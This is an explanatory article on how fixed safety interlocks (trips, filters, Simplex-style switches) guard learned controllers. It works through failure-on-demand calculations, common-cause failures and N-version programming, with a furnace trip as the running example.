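# How reliably fixed safety interlocks guard learned controllers: failure on demand and common-cause failure

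## What a fixed interlock does, and how its failures are counted

A safety interlock is a device that stops a machine from doing harm when its ordinary controls fail to. One example is the mechanism that keeps lift doors shut while the lift is moving. Engineers have long put interlocks around human operators and conventional automatic controls in chemical plants, reactors, railways and aircraft. More recently, they have also put them around learned controllers. A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on its training, whereas older controllers followed rules written by a person. The interlock itself does not learn. Its purpose is to catch the controller's mistakes, so its value depends on how often it fails to catch one.

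Engineers pair the two because they cannot yet verify the controller to the standard that dangerous machinery requires. In commercial aviation, designers must account for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such safety layers. Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks, so Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) may go too far in *Synergistic Simplex* when they call machine-learning components "inherently unverifiable". But they add that the proof methods do not scale to the large networks in modern self-driving software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists what goes wrong in practice. A network may meet inputs unlike its training data, or inputs that an attacker has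 subtly altered. It may also produce a correct output too late, because the software and chips that run networks have good average response times but poor worst-case ones.

The interlock has an easier job than the controller because it does not have to drive well or burn fuel efficiently, so its designers can leave those goals out of the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues claim that verifying the interlock gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as a split between capability and authority. The controller proposes actions, which reach the physical machine only while the safety layer's conditions hold.

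### Trip, filter and switch

The oldest form of interlock is the trip. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature or pressure, and a logic unit compares the reading with a preset limit. If the reading passes the limit, the logic unit operates a final element, typically a valve or a breaker, which puts the plant into a safe state. This must all happen before an accident does, so a trip needs a safe state that the plant can reach in time. Shutting down provides one for a furnace, which can go cold, but not for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

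A filter leaves the machine running and alters individual actions. The crudest filter is a clamp: if commands must lie between −1 and 1, it replaces the controller's command u with max(−1, min(1, u)). A clamp takes no account of what the machine is doing, though, and full throttle is harmless on an open road and fatal near a wall. The more capable kind that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the active set invariance filter, solves a small optimisation problem at each moment. Given the machine's state x and the controller's desired action u_des, it finds the action u that

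minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i.

The filter picks the action closest to the desired one that satisfies every safety constraint in the current state. Far from danger, it leaves the desired action unchanged.

Choosing the constraints is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. A safe state is therefore one from which the machine can avoid harm indefinitely, and the set of such states is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has occurred yet. For a vehicle that can brake at one unit of deceleration and is a distance d from the wall, the highest safe approach speed is √(2d). The filter has to act when the vehicle reaches that limit, well before it reaches the wall.

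The third form switches control to a trusted backup. Its standard version is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Lui Sha. In the simplest algorithm, a monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the controller's proposed action would produce. If the backup controller could keep the machine safe starting from that state, the action goes through; otherwise the backup's action goes to the motors or valves. Another version simulates the backup's rescue manoeuvre at every step and switches when the manoeuvre is about to become impossible.

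The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works in this second way. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, then rolls the wings level and pulls up if that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 it recovered an aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student pilot passed out in a 9g turn. The same structure can guard a network instead of a human pilot. Nesti and colleagues built it around learned components on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults those components would have caused. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies it to a controller trained by imitation, with experiments on a physical platform. The paper also identifies the practical weak point, which is that the monitor will take control unnecessarily if designers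 estimate the backup's safe region too cautiously.

### What "fixed" covers

An interlock is fixed if training the controller does not change any part of it, including its sensors, limits and logic, and any prediction model or backup controller it uses. A fixed interlock can still change in other ways, because valves corrode, sensors drift, and a technician with the right password can alter a limit.

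The harder case is an interlock with fixed logic that gets its inputs from a learned component. Suppose a car's emergency braking logic never changes but relies on a neural network to locate the lane. The interlock is only partly fixed, because the braking behaves differently each time someone retrains the network.

Bansal and colleagues start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that avoids this. Its safety layer finds obstacles by running a classical algorithm on lidar (laser ranging) data. The algorithm has a geometric guarantee that it will detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The drawback is that the safety layer's only override is a full stop. Their own design also lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, which reduces unnecessary braking. They acknowledge that certification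 standards prohibit feeding unverifiable learned outputs into a safety layer, and that doing so carelessly opens a new path for faults. They therefore set formal conditions on how faults may spread between modules, and prove that the original guarantee still holds under those conditions. Anyone assigning a failure probability to such an interlock has to check those conditions too.

### A furnace and its trip

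In a furnace, for example, a learned controller might read the temperatures every few seconds and adjust a control valve on the fuel line. A separate high-temperature trip guards against overheating. It has its own temperature sensor, its own logic unit with a preset limit, and a shut-off valve on the same fuel line. When the sensor's reading passes the limit, the logic unit closes the shut-off valve and the furnace cools. The controller cannot reopen that valve.

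A demand is an occasion on which the trip must act to prevent harm. The controller may create one by over-firing in conditions unlike any in its training, or the control valve may create one by jamming open while the controller works correctly. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the trip fails to prevent the harm during a demand, including by closing the valve too late.

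A spurious trip is the opposite error, in which the shut-off valve closes when there was no demand, perhaps because the sensor has drifted and reads high. It interrupts production and can also reduce safety. Hobbs and colleagues recount that one pilot interviewed during the development of the F-16 system said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. For lift doors, avoiding spurious trips is the lower priority, because a door that reopens for nobody is a small nuisance compared with one that closes on someone.

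IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts a trip's failures by cause into random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, largely follows that split. A random hardware failure is a part breaking or wearing out at an unpredictable time, such as when the shut-off valve corrodes and sticks open. A systematic failure comes from a design fault, meaning a mistake in specification, logic or configuration. For example, the logic might average the temperature over a whole minute to suppress noise, and so react too slowly when the furnace heats up unusually fast. The trip will then fail in the same way every time that kind of overheating occurs, and so will a brand-new copy, because the fault is in the design and not in a broken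 part.

In a common-cause failure, two or more parts that should back each other up fail from one shared cause. If the owner fits a second shut-off valve in series and dirt in the fuel jams both, the second valve provides no extra protection. A shared cause can also affect both the controller and the trip. A technician who calibrates both temperature sensors against the same faulty reference may leave both reading 80 degrees low. The controller then over-fires, and the trip's logic unit receives a reading too low to trigger a shutdown. Running several copies of the same software gives little protection against common-cause failures. Bansal and colleagues point out that such redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which is why designers turn to different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

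### Two quantities with one name

Engineers use "pfd" for two quantities that behave quite differently, and a good deal of confusion about interlocks starts there.

The first describes hardware. A trip may sit idle for months, and if its valve sticks during that time nobody notices until either a demand arrives or a technician carries out a proof test, the periodic check meant to reveal hidden failures. Suppose the test is yearly and the valve sticks after nine months. For the remaining three months the furnace has no protection, and the repair adds a little more time. IEC 61508 works with an average of this exposure, written PFDavg. If U(t) is the probability that the trip is unable to work at time t, and τ is the interval between proof tests, then

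PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫ U(t) dt, taken over the interval.

Over the long run, that equals the average share of time the trip is unable to act. U(t) is lowest just after a test and climbs until the next one. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a text based on Marvin Rausand's textbook on the subject, treats both the pfd and the spurious trip rate as quantities that vary within the test interval and that engineers usually report as averages. The average is the right figure only if a demand is equally likely at any time. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, attaches that condition in its process safety glossary when it describes the share of time in the failed state as the main concern.

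The second quantity is the probability that a trip in perfect working order mishandles a demand because of its design. If one overheating event in 500 is too fast for the one-minute averaging to catch in time, the design's pfd is 0.002. The logic is deterministic, so the probability comes from not knowing which kind of overheating will occur next. A yearly proof test doesn't lower this figure, because the valve closes and the logic unit responds, and the technician finds nothing to repair.

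*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* discusses software in safety functions that have to act only on demand. It treats Bernoulli-pfd as the constant chance of failure in a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials, like coin tosses. It argues that this quantity is unrelated to PFDavg, because PFDavg is an average over time and a demand occupies only an instant. By this argument, a finite number of instants adds nothing to the average, so software that fails only while handling a demand contributes exactly zero to PFDavg.

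This seems right as mathematics about a time average, but in practice it means the calculated PFDavg can be very small for a trip whose logic fails on a large share of real demands. The furnace owner needs to know both the PFDavg and the share of demands the logic mishandles. The same text suggests how to combine them by modelling a software safety function as failing with probability 1 while unavailable and with some constant probability p while ready. If the furnace valve is stuck for an average of 0.5% of the time (about 44 hours a year) and the design mishandles 0.2% of demands, the overall chance of failure on a randomly timed demand is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.002, or just under 0.007.

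### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the most dependable. It has two scales, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for functions that act frequently or all the time.

| Level | Low-demand operation: average pfd | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
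| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The furnace trip is a low-demand function, and its hardware figure of 0.005 would fall in the SIL 2 band. The reciprocal of the figure is the factor by which the trip reduces risk, so a SIL 2 function divides the accident rate by 100 to 1,000 if its figure holds in use.

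A filter that corrects a controller many times a minute should be measured on the other scale, by its rate of dangerous failures. Demands come so often that one will follow a hidden failure almost at once, so the share of time spent in a failed state is no longer informative. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that any dangerous failure of a high-demand function may result in a hazardous event.

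To claim a level on either scale, a system must also meet the standard's separate requirements on systematic failures, which include failures caused by design faults. The second edition of IEC 61508 is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft definitions for that edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keep the low-demand, high-demand and continuous modes and include artificial intelligence among the defined classes of software.

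### Accident rate as a product

With a demand rate and a pfd in hand, the accident rate follows:

accident rate = demand rate × pfd.

If the furnace overheats dangerously twice a year and the trip fails on 0.7% of those occasions, the expected rate is 0.014 accidents a year, or about one every 70 years. This reasoning dates back to at least 1975, when Mogan, Gray and Stewart credited it to de Heer, an engineer at Dutch State Mines, in *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*. De Heer showed how to calculate the probability of a dangerous event from three estimates: how often the hazard arises, how often the protective device fails, and how often someone inspects and repairs it.

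The formula is attractive for learned controllers because it splits the work in two. One team can establish the trip's pfd once, while another retrains the controller as often as it likes and counts how many demands each new version makes. If retraining halves the number of dangerous overheats, the accident rate should also halve.

This works only if the pfd does not depend on which controller makes the demands, so the 0.7% must be the same for last year's controller and next year's. That is easy to accept for a stuck valve, which is stuck whichever controller is running the furnace. The slow averaging logic has the same pfd for every controller only if fast overheats always make up one in 500 of the demands.

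The formula also requires the trip's failures to be independent of the demands, because multiplying the two numbers treats the trip as being in its average condition at every demand. An event that both creates a demand and disables the trip violates this assumption. In the case of the technician with the faulty reference, the error that makes the controller over-fire has already left the trip unable to detect it, so the chance of failure on that demand is 1, however low the average is.

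## Calculating failure on demand and spurious trips from component failure rates

The product formula requires a pfd, but the furnace owner cannot measure it by observing the trip, because at one or two demands a year, a hundred demands would take decades. Failures of similar parts across many plants can be observed more often, so engineers calculate the hardware part of the pfd from the failure rates of those parts. They calculate the rate of spurious trips from similar data. The calculations are short, but the results depend heavily on which failures the engineer treats as independent.

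### One channel

A channel is a complete chain from sensor through logic unit to valve, and the furnace trip has one. Only some of its failures are dangerous. A shut-off valve that sticks open can no longer stop the fuel, but one that closes by itself only shuts the furnace down. Some dangerous failures can be detected immediately. For example, a broken sensor wire produces an impossible reading, so the logic unit can raise an alarm and a technician can fix the wire the same day. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives an example of a sensor with three detectable dangerous failures for every hidden one. The detectable failures contribute less than 1% of the sensor's pfd, and the hidden ones contribute the rest because they last much longer.

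Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures, and assume it is constant over the channel's working life. A channel that worked at time 0 has then failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. Averaging over the interval τ between proof tests gives

pfd = (1/τ) ∫ λt dt = λτ/2.

The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) derives the same result more intuitively. The channel fails in a given interval with probability λτ, and if it fails, it has been broken for half the interval on average by the time someone tests it.

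Suppose the furnace trip's hidden failures occur at 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour for the valve, 0.8×10⁻⁶ for the sensor and 0.1×10⁻⁶ for the logic unit. Any one of them disables the trip, so the rates add up to λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. With a yearly test, τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.0175, so the pfd is 8.8×10⁻³, inside the SIL 2 band but close to its upper edge. The valve contributes 4.8×10⁻³ of the pfd, in line with the earlier assumption that it is stuck about 0.5% of the time.

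The owner will find it hard to check this λ against experience. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use the same failure rate and test interval and find that a device goes through about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one reveals a hidden failure. Even a site with 25 such devices would find only about one failure every two years. The owner therefore has to take λ from a manufacturer or an industry database, and neither is fully reliable. The 61508 Association warns that rates for similar components often differ by a factor of three either way, depending on where they operate. For the furnace, that gives a pfd between 0.003 and 0.026, and the upper part of that range is only SIL 1. Lundteigen adds that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their rates, although she expects those faults to be the largest contributor in operation. Databases of field failures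 tend to give rates that are too high, because they count more than random hardware failures.

The λτ/2 formula also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure. Lundteigen suggests that a realistic test might find 85% to 95% of them, and that the rest remain until someone overhauls or replaces the device. If the furnace test finds 90% and the owner renews the trip every ten years, the remaining 10% effectively have a test interval of ten years instead of one. The pfd becomes 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088, or about 0.017, which is nearly double the original figure and outside the SIL 2 range.

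### A second channel

The obvious remedy is to fit a second complete channel, either of which can shut off the fuel. If the two fail independently, both have failed by time t with probability (λt)², and the average over the interval is

pfd = (λτ)²/3.

For the furnace this is 1.0×10⁻⁴, about 86 times better than one channel.

The integral gives (λτ)²/3, whereas squaring the single-channel average gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low by a quarter. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to systems with redundant channels, attributes the difference to testing both channels at the same time. Each channel's probability of having failed is then lowest just after a test and highest just before the next one, so the two probabilities rise and fall together. Multiplying their time averages therefore gives the wrong answer even when the channels fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD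 formulas in IEC 61508*, explain the 3 in the denominator by downtime, since the first hidden failure lasts half the test interval on average and the second lasts a third of it.

Testing the channels six months apart removes some of this overlap. The average then works out at 5(λτ)²/24, or 6.4×10⁻⁵.

The larger problem is that the breakdowns are not independent. Dirt in the fuel can jam both valves. The usual way to allow for this is the beta factor, β, the assumed fraction of one channel's failures that also disable its twin. The remaining failures, at a rate of (1 − β)λ, are independent. The shared ones act like a single extra component that fails at rate βλ and has no backup:

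pfd = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β at 5%, the furnace interlock's probability of failure on demand is 0.9×10⁻⁴ + 4.4×10⁻⁴, or 5.3×10⁻⁴. Common causes account for 83% of this, although they cause only one in twenty of each channel's failures, because a single shared failure disables both channels, while independent failures must overlap to do the same. The second channel now reduces the probability of failure by a factor of 16 or 17 instead of 86.

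Adding a third or fourth channel hardly lowers the probability of failure on demand once common-cause failures are included. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test and β at 5%, Lundteigen calculates 2.4×10⁻⁴ for two channels and 2.2×10⁻⁴ for either three or four. If she leaves common causes out, the four-channel figure drops to 1.2×10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 850 million demands. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) probably had results like that in mind when they warned in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that uncritical analysis can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. They recommend using the calculations to compare designs, and say that the results are not the true value.

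Staggering the tests protects against common-cause failures better than adding a third channel. If a technician who finds one channel broken immediately tests the other, a shared failure can go undetected only until the next test of either channel, so the common-cause term halves. Together with the smaller independent term, this lowers the furnace pfd to 2.8×10⁻⁴ without new equipment.

These results depend on β, which is hard to estimate. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical for hidden dangerous failures. Common-cause failures are rare, so estimating β takes a good deal of expert judgement even with operating records. For new equipment, an assessor often uses a checklist instead. In the one Lundteigen adapts from IEC 62061, a standard for machinery, a design earns points for measures such as separate cable routes, different sensing principles, and having designers who understand common-cause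 failures. A total of 36 to 65 points gives a β of 5%, and 66 to 85 points gives 2%. Preventing cross-connections between channels is worth two points, so it can raise a design's score from 64 to 66 and cut the calculated furnace pfd from 5.3×10⁻⁴ to 2.7×10⁻⁴. It's hard to believe that this one measure halves the risk, so the checklist is more useful as a list of precautions than as a way to measure β.

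### Spurious trips and voting

A second channel increases false trips as well as hardware costs. Suppose each channel also has failures that close the valve unnecessarily, at a rate of 5×10⁻⁶ per hour. One channel then trips falsely 0.044 times a year, or about once in 23 years. With two channels, false trips are about twice as frequent, because either channel can shut off the fuel by mistake.

Designers often deliberately accept false trips to avoid hidden failures. A shut-off valve that needs power to stay open will close when the power fails, so the failure causes a visible shutdown instead of silently disabling the trip. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that this kind of fail-safe design may make a system prone to false trips. It also reports weaknesses in the existing formulas for the spurious trip rate, so the simple sums here give only rough comparisons.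 Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, write that false trips interrupt production and can also put stress on components and create hazards while operators restore the system.

Voting lets the designer trade failures on demand against spurious trips. In two-out-of-three voting, the fuel shuts off only when at least two of three channels signal a shutdown, so a single faulty channel can neither cause a false shutdown nor prevent a needed one. The trip fails if any two channels have failed. There are three such pairs, each contributing (λτ)²/3, so the independent part of the pfd is (λτ)².

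The table compares four arrangements of the furnace trip, assuming that β is 5% for both kinds of failure and that a technician repairs a falsely tripping channel within a day. The real values of β may differ.

| Arrangement | pfd if all failures are independent | pfd with β = 5% | Spurious trips a year with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8×10⁻³ | 8.8×10⁻³ | 0.044 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 0.085 |
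| Two channels, both must agree | 1.8×10⁻² | 1.7×10⁻² | 0.002 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3.1×10⁻⁴ | 7.2×10⁻⁴ | 0.002 |

If every failure were independent, two-out-of-three voting would have three times the probability of failure on demand of the two-channel trip. With common causes included, its probability is only about a third higher, and it produces roughly one-fortieth as many false trips. Nearly all of those false trips come from shared causes, because two channels would independently trip falsely within the same day only about once in 30,000 years.

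However, the basic beta factor model may underestimate the three-channel design's probability of failure on demand. It assumes that a common cause disables every channel, but a cause that disables any two is enough to defeat two-out-of-three voting. The Norwegian PDS method described by Hauge and colleagues corrects for this with a multiplier, which Lundteigen gives as 2.0 for this arrangement. The multiplier raises the furnace figure to about 1.2×10⁻³, which moves it from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

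A designer can also choose a different arrangement for each part of the chain. In Lundteigen's main worked example, three pressure sensors in a two-out-of-three vote feed a single logic unit, and either of two valves can stop the flow. The total pfd is 7.4×10⁻⁴ without common-cause failures and 2.2×10⁻³ with them. She assigns the valves the highest failure rate and a β of 10%, and their shared failures account for more than half of the larger figure, so better sensors would make little difference.

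### When demands come often

The calculation so far has not used the demand rate. Suppose the furnace goes back to its single channel and its controller creates 0.5 demands a year. The product formula gives 0.5 × 0.0088, or 0.0044 accidents a year. If a badly retrained controller creates 50 demands a year, the formula gives 0.44 accidents a year.

That second figure is far too high if every accident reveals the broken trip and the owner repairs it before restarting. Each hidden failure can then cause at most one accident. Hidden failures occur at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760, or 0.0175 a year, so accidents cannot be more frequent than that. The product formula gives 0.44 because it assumes that nobody repairs the trip until the yearly test. Under that assumption, a hidden failure lasts six months on average and, at 50 demands a year, causes 25 accidents.

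A better formula comes from asking whether a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random at D per year, and τ and λ are also in years, then

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)].

When Dτ is small, the bracket is close to Dτ/2, so the result is close to the earlier product, D × λτ/2. As Dτ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result approaches λ.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year, product formula | Accidents a year, with repair after each accident |
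|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0044 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.017 |

The two columns start to differ at around one demand a year, which is also Lundteigen's boundary between low-demand and high-demand operation. On the high-demand scale, the single-channel trip has a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and falls in the SIL 1 band, although its pfd was in the SIL 2 band. Adding a second channel with β at 5% lowers the rate to 1.3×10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.0012 a year, and common-cause failures account for about three-quarters of that.

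When demands are frequent, more frequent proof tests also do little to reduce the risk, because a demand will usually occur before a test reveals the broken trip. Improving the controller to reduce demands doesn't help much either. Halving them from 50 to 25 a year lowers the accident rate by only about 2%, whereas halving them from 0.5 a year would lower it by nearly half. Self-revealing failures matter more too, because the next demand may come before the repair even if an alarm reports the failure. Lundteigen therefore counts these failures in the high-demand calculation unless they force the machine into a safe state.

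The ceiling doesn't apply if people overlook the accidents, as they might with a warehouse robot that scrapes the shelves, because nobody then repairs the trip early. The product formula is correct in that case. The ceiling also doesn't apply to design faults. The slow averaging logic in the furnace trip mishandles 0.2% of demands even when every part works. At 0.5 demands a year, that adds 0.001 accidents a year, well below the hardware figure. At 50 demands a year, it adds 0.1, about six times the hardware ceiling, and the number keeps growing with the demand rate until someone corrects the logic. The hardware calculation may therefore cover only a small part of the risk for an interlock behind a controller that makes many mistakes.

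### Causes shared with the controller

A beta factor describes two channels of the interlock failing together. The interlock then stays disabled, and the demand comes later from a separate cause. A cause shared with the controller, such as the faulty calibration reference, disables the interlock and creates the demand at the same time.

Suppose the furnace's controller and trip share one temperature sensor, which drifts low at a rate of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, in addition to the trip's other hidden failures. Each drift causes an accident because the controller over-fires and the trip doesn't activate. This adds 5×10⁻⁷ × 8,760, or 0.0044 accidents a year. The product formula already gave 0.0044 accidents a year at 0.5 ordinary demands a year, so sharing the sensor doubles the total.

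An engineer could easily miss this by counting the drift as just another source of demands. Multiplying 0.0044 by the trip's pfd of 0.0088 would then give 0.00004 extra accidents a year, about a hundredth of the true figure. If the trip had its own sensor, equally prone to drift, the drift would be an ordinary hidden failure. It would raise the pfd by 0.0022 and add about 0.001 accidents a year, about a quarter of what the shared sensor adds.

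Testing the rest of the trip ten times as often would cut the ordinary accidents to 0.0004 a year, but wouldn't change the 0.0044 a year that come from the shared sensor. Calibration can catch slow drift in that sensor, but not drift that overheats the furnace within days. Two separate sensors, with an alarm for when they disagree, would address the problem directly. Researchers can also test for this weakness by feeding the same faulty measurement to a learned controller and its interlock.

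None of this contradicts the textbook method, which excludes shared causes at the outset. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the average pfd for interlocks that operate independently of the control system. Their example is a storage tank whose control valve opens by mistake, with a separate level sensor, logic unit and valve to prevent an overflow. Lundteigen calls a failure that strikes two supposedly independent safety systems an external common-cause failure, and leaves it out of her calculations. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a protection layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer that the safety case relies on. Read literally, hardly any interlock in the same building as its controller would pass. The practical task is to find the shared causes and deal with them one at a time. For the furnace,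 the search would cover at least these:

| What the two share | How one fault can create the demand and defeat the trip |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A sensor reads low, so the controller adds fuel and the reading never reaches the trip limit. |
| Valves | The trip closes the same valve that the controller adjusts, and that valve jams open. |
| Power | A supply failure stops the controller with the fuel flowing, and the shut-off valve needs power to close. |
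| Computing hardware | Both programs run on one processor, which freezes and holds the last fuel command. |
| Timing | An overloaded network delivers old temperatures to both, so both react too late. |
| Configuration | An engineer enters the wrong sensor type in a shared settings file, and both programs convert the signal to a temperature that is too low. |
| Maintenance | A technician calibrates both sensors against the same faulty reference. |
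| Specification authors | The same people assume that the roof is the hottest point and put both sensors there, and a misaligned burner then overheats a wall. |

Buying separate equipment removes only some common causes of failure. Lundteigen describes two overpressure trips in entirely separate safety systems that still use the same type of pressure sensor, the same controller vendor and similar valves, and are maintained by the same staff following identical procedures. She distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the feature that lets one cause affect several devices. A mistake in a calibration procedure is a root cause, and using that procedure on every sensor is a coupling factor. An engineer can address either one. For the overpressure trips, she proposes replacing one with a mechanical relief valve, which removes most of the coupling factors because it has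 no electronic sensor or software.

Proof tests can also miss shared causes of failure. A technician normally tests shutdown valves one at a time, and each may close perfectly. In an emergency, they may all have to close together, and Lundteigen points out that their shared hydraulic or compressed-air supply may not be strong enough.

Engineers can estimate the rates at which sensors, valves, power supplies and processors fail, so each can be a separate term in the sum. Lundteigen and Rausand treat loss of power this way, as an extra component in series with the rest of the trip. The mistaken belief about the furnace roof has no failure rate, since it is present from the day the furnace starts. How often it causes an accident depends on how often a burner goes out of line and what the controller does when that happens.

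## Why the interlock's failure probability depends on the controller it guards

A design fault, such as putting both of the furnace's temperature sensors in the roof, has no failure rate. It still contributes to the probability of failure on demand (pfd), because nobody knows which demand will come next. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows how to define that contribution.

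They start from the set of all possible demands, where each demand is a complete history of temperatures, pressures and flows. The demands that a design mishandles form its failure set. If demand x arrives with probability Q(x), then

pfd = Σ Q(x), summed over the demands in the failure set.

The interlock's design determines the failure set, but Q depends on everything around the interlock, including the controller. If a retrained controller raises the share of overheats too fast for the trip's averaging logic from one in 500 to one in 50, the pfd rises from 0.002 to 0.02, even though the trip is unchanged.

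The controller's mistakes may fall in the interlock's failure set more often than chance would predict, even though different people built the two for different purposes. Software engineers once expected a similar separation to keep backup programs from failing together more often than chance, but they were wrong.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two that are each wrong once in 1,000 inputs will be wrong together once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

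Students wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each version reads radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version that had already been through several million tests.

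Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together more often than expected. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times, so the pair would have had about two joint failures if they failed independently, but they had 325.

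About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged.

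Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

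The main finding has held up when AI systems write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs in three languages that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, they counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, for which many agents computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all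 three.

A second program can still be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, three-way voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. In the 1986 data, triples were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although Littlewood and colleagues point out that some triples were worse than some single programs. But we can't simply multiply two pfds of 10⁻³ to get 10⁻⁶. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that calculation at very low failure rates either.

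### Hard demands

People who never meet can still make the same mistake, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee built a probability model on this idea in 1985. Suppose two teams separately program the two channels of a furnace trip. Let θ(x), the difficulty of demand x, be the probability that a program from such a team fails on x. The model assumes that the teams work with perfect independence, so both channels fail on a given demand x with probability θ(x)². The average over all demands is then

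P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two pfds. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every demand is equally hard. It remains even though the teams work independently, because when one channel fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five invented kinds of demand:

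| Share of all demands | Chance that a newly written program fails |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 0.05% | 0.3 |

A single program has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

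Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to teams that work by different methods, A and B, and so find different things difficult:

P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

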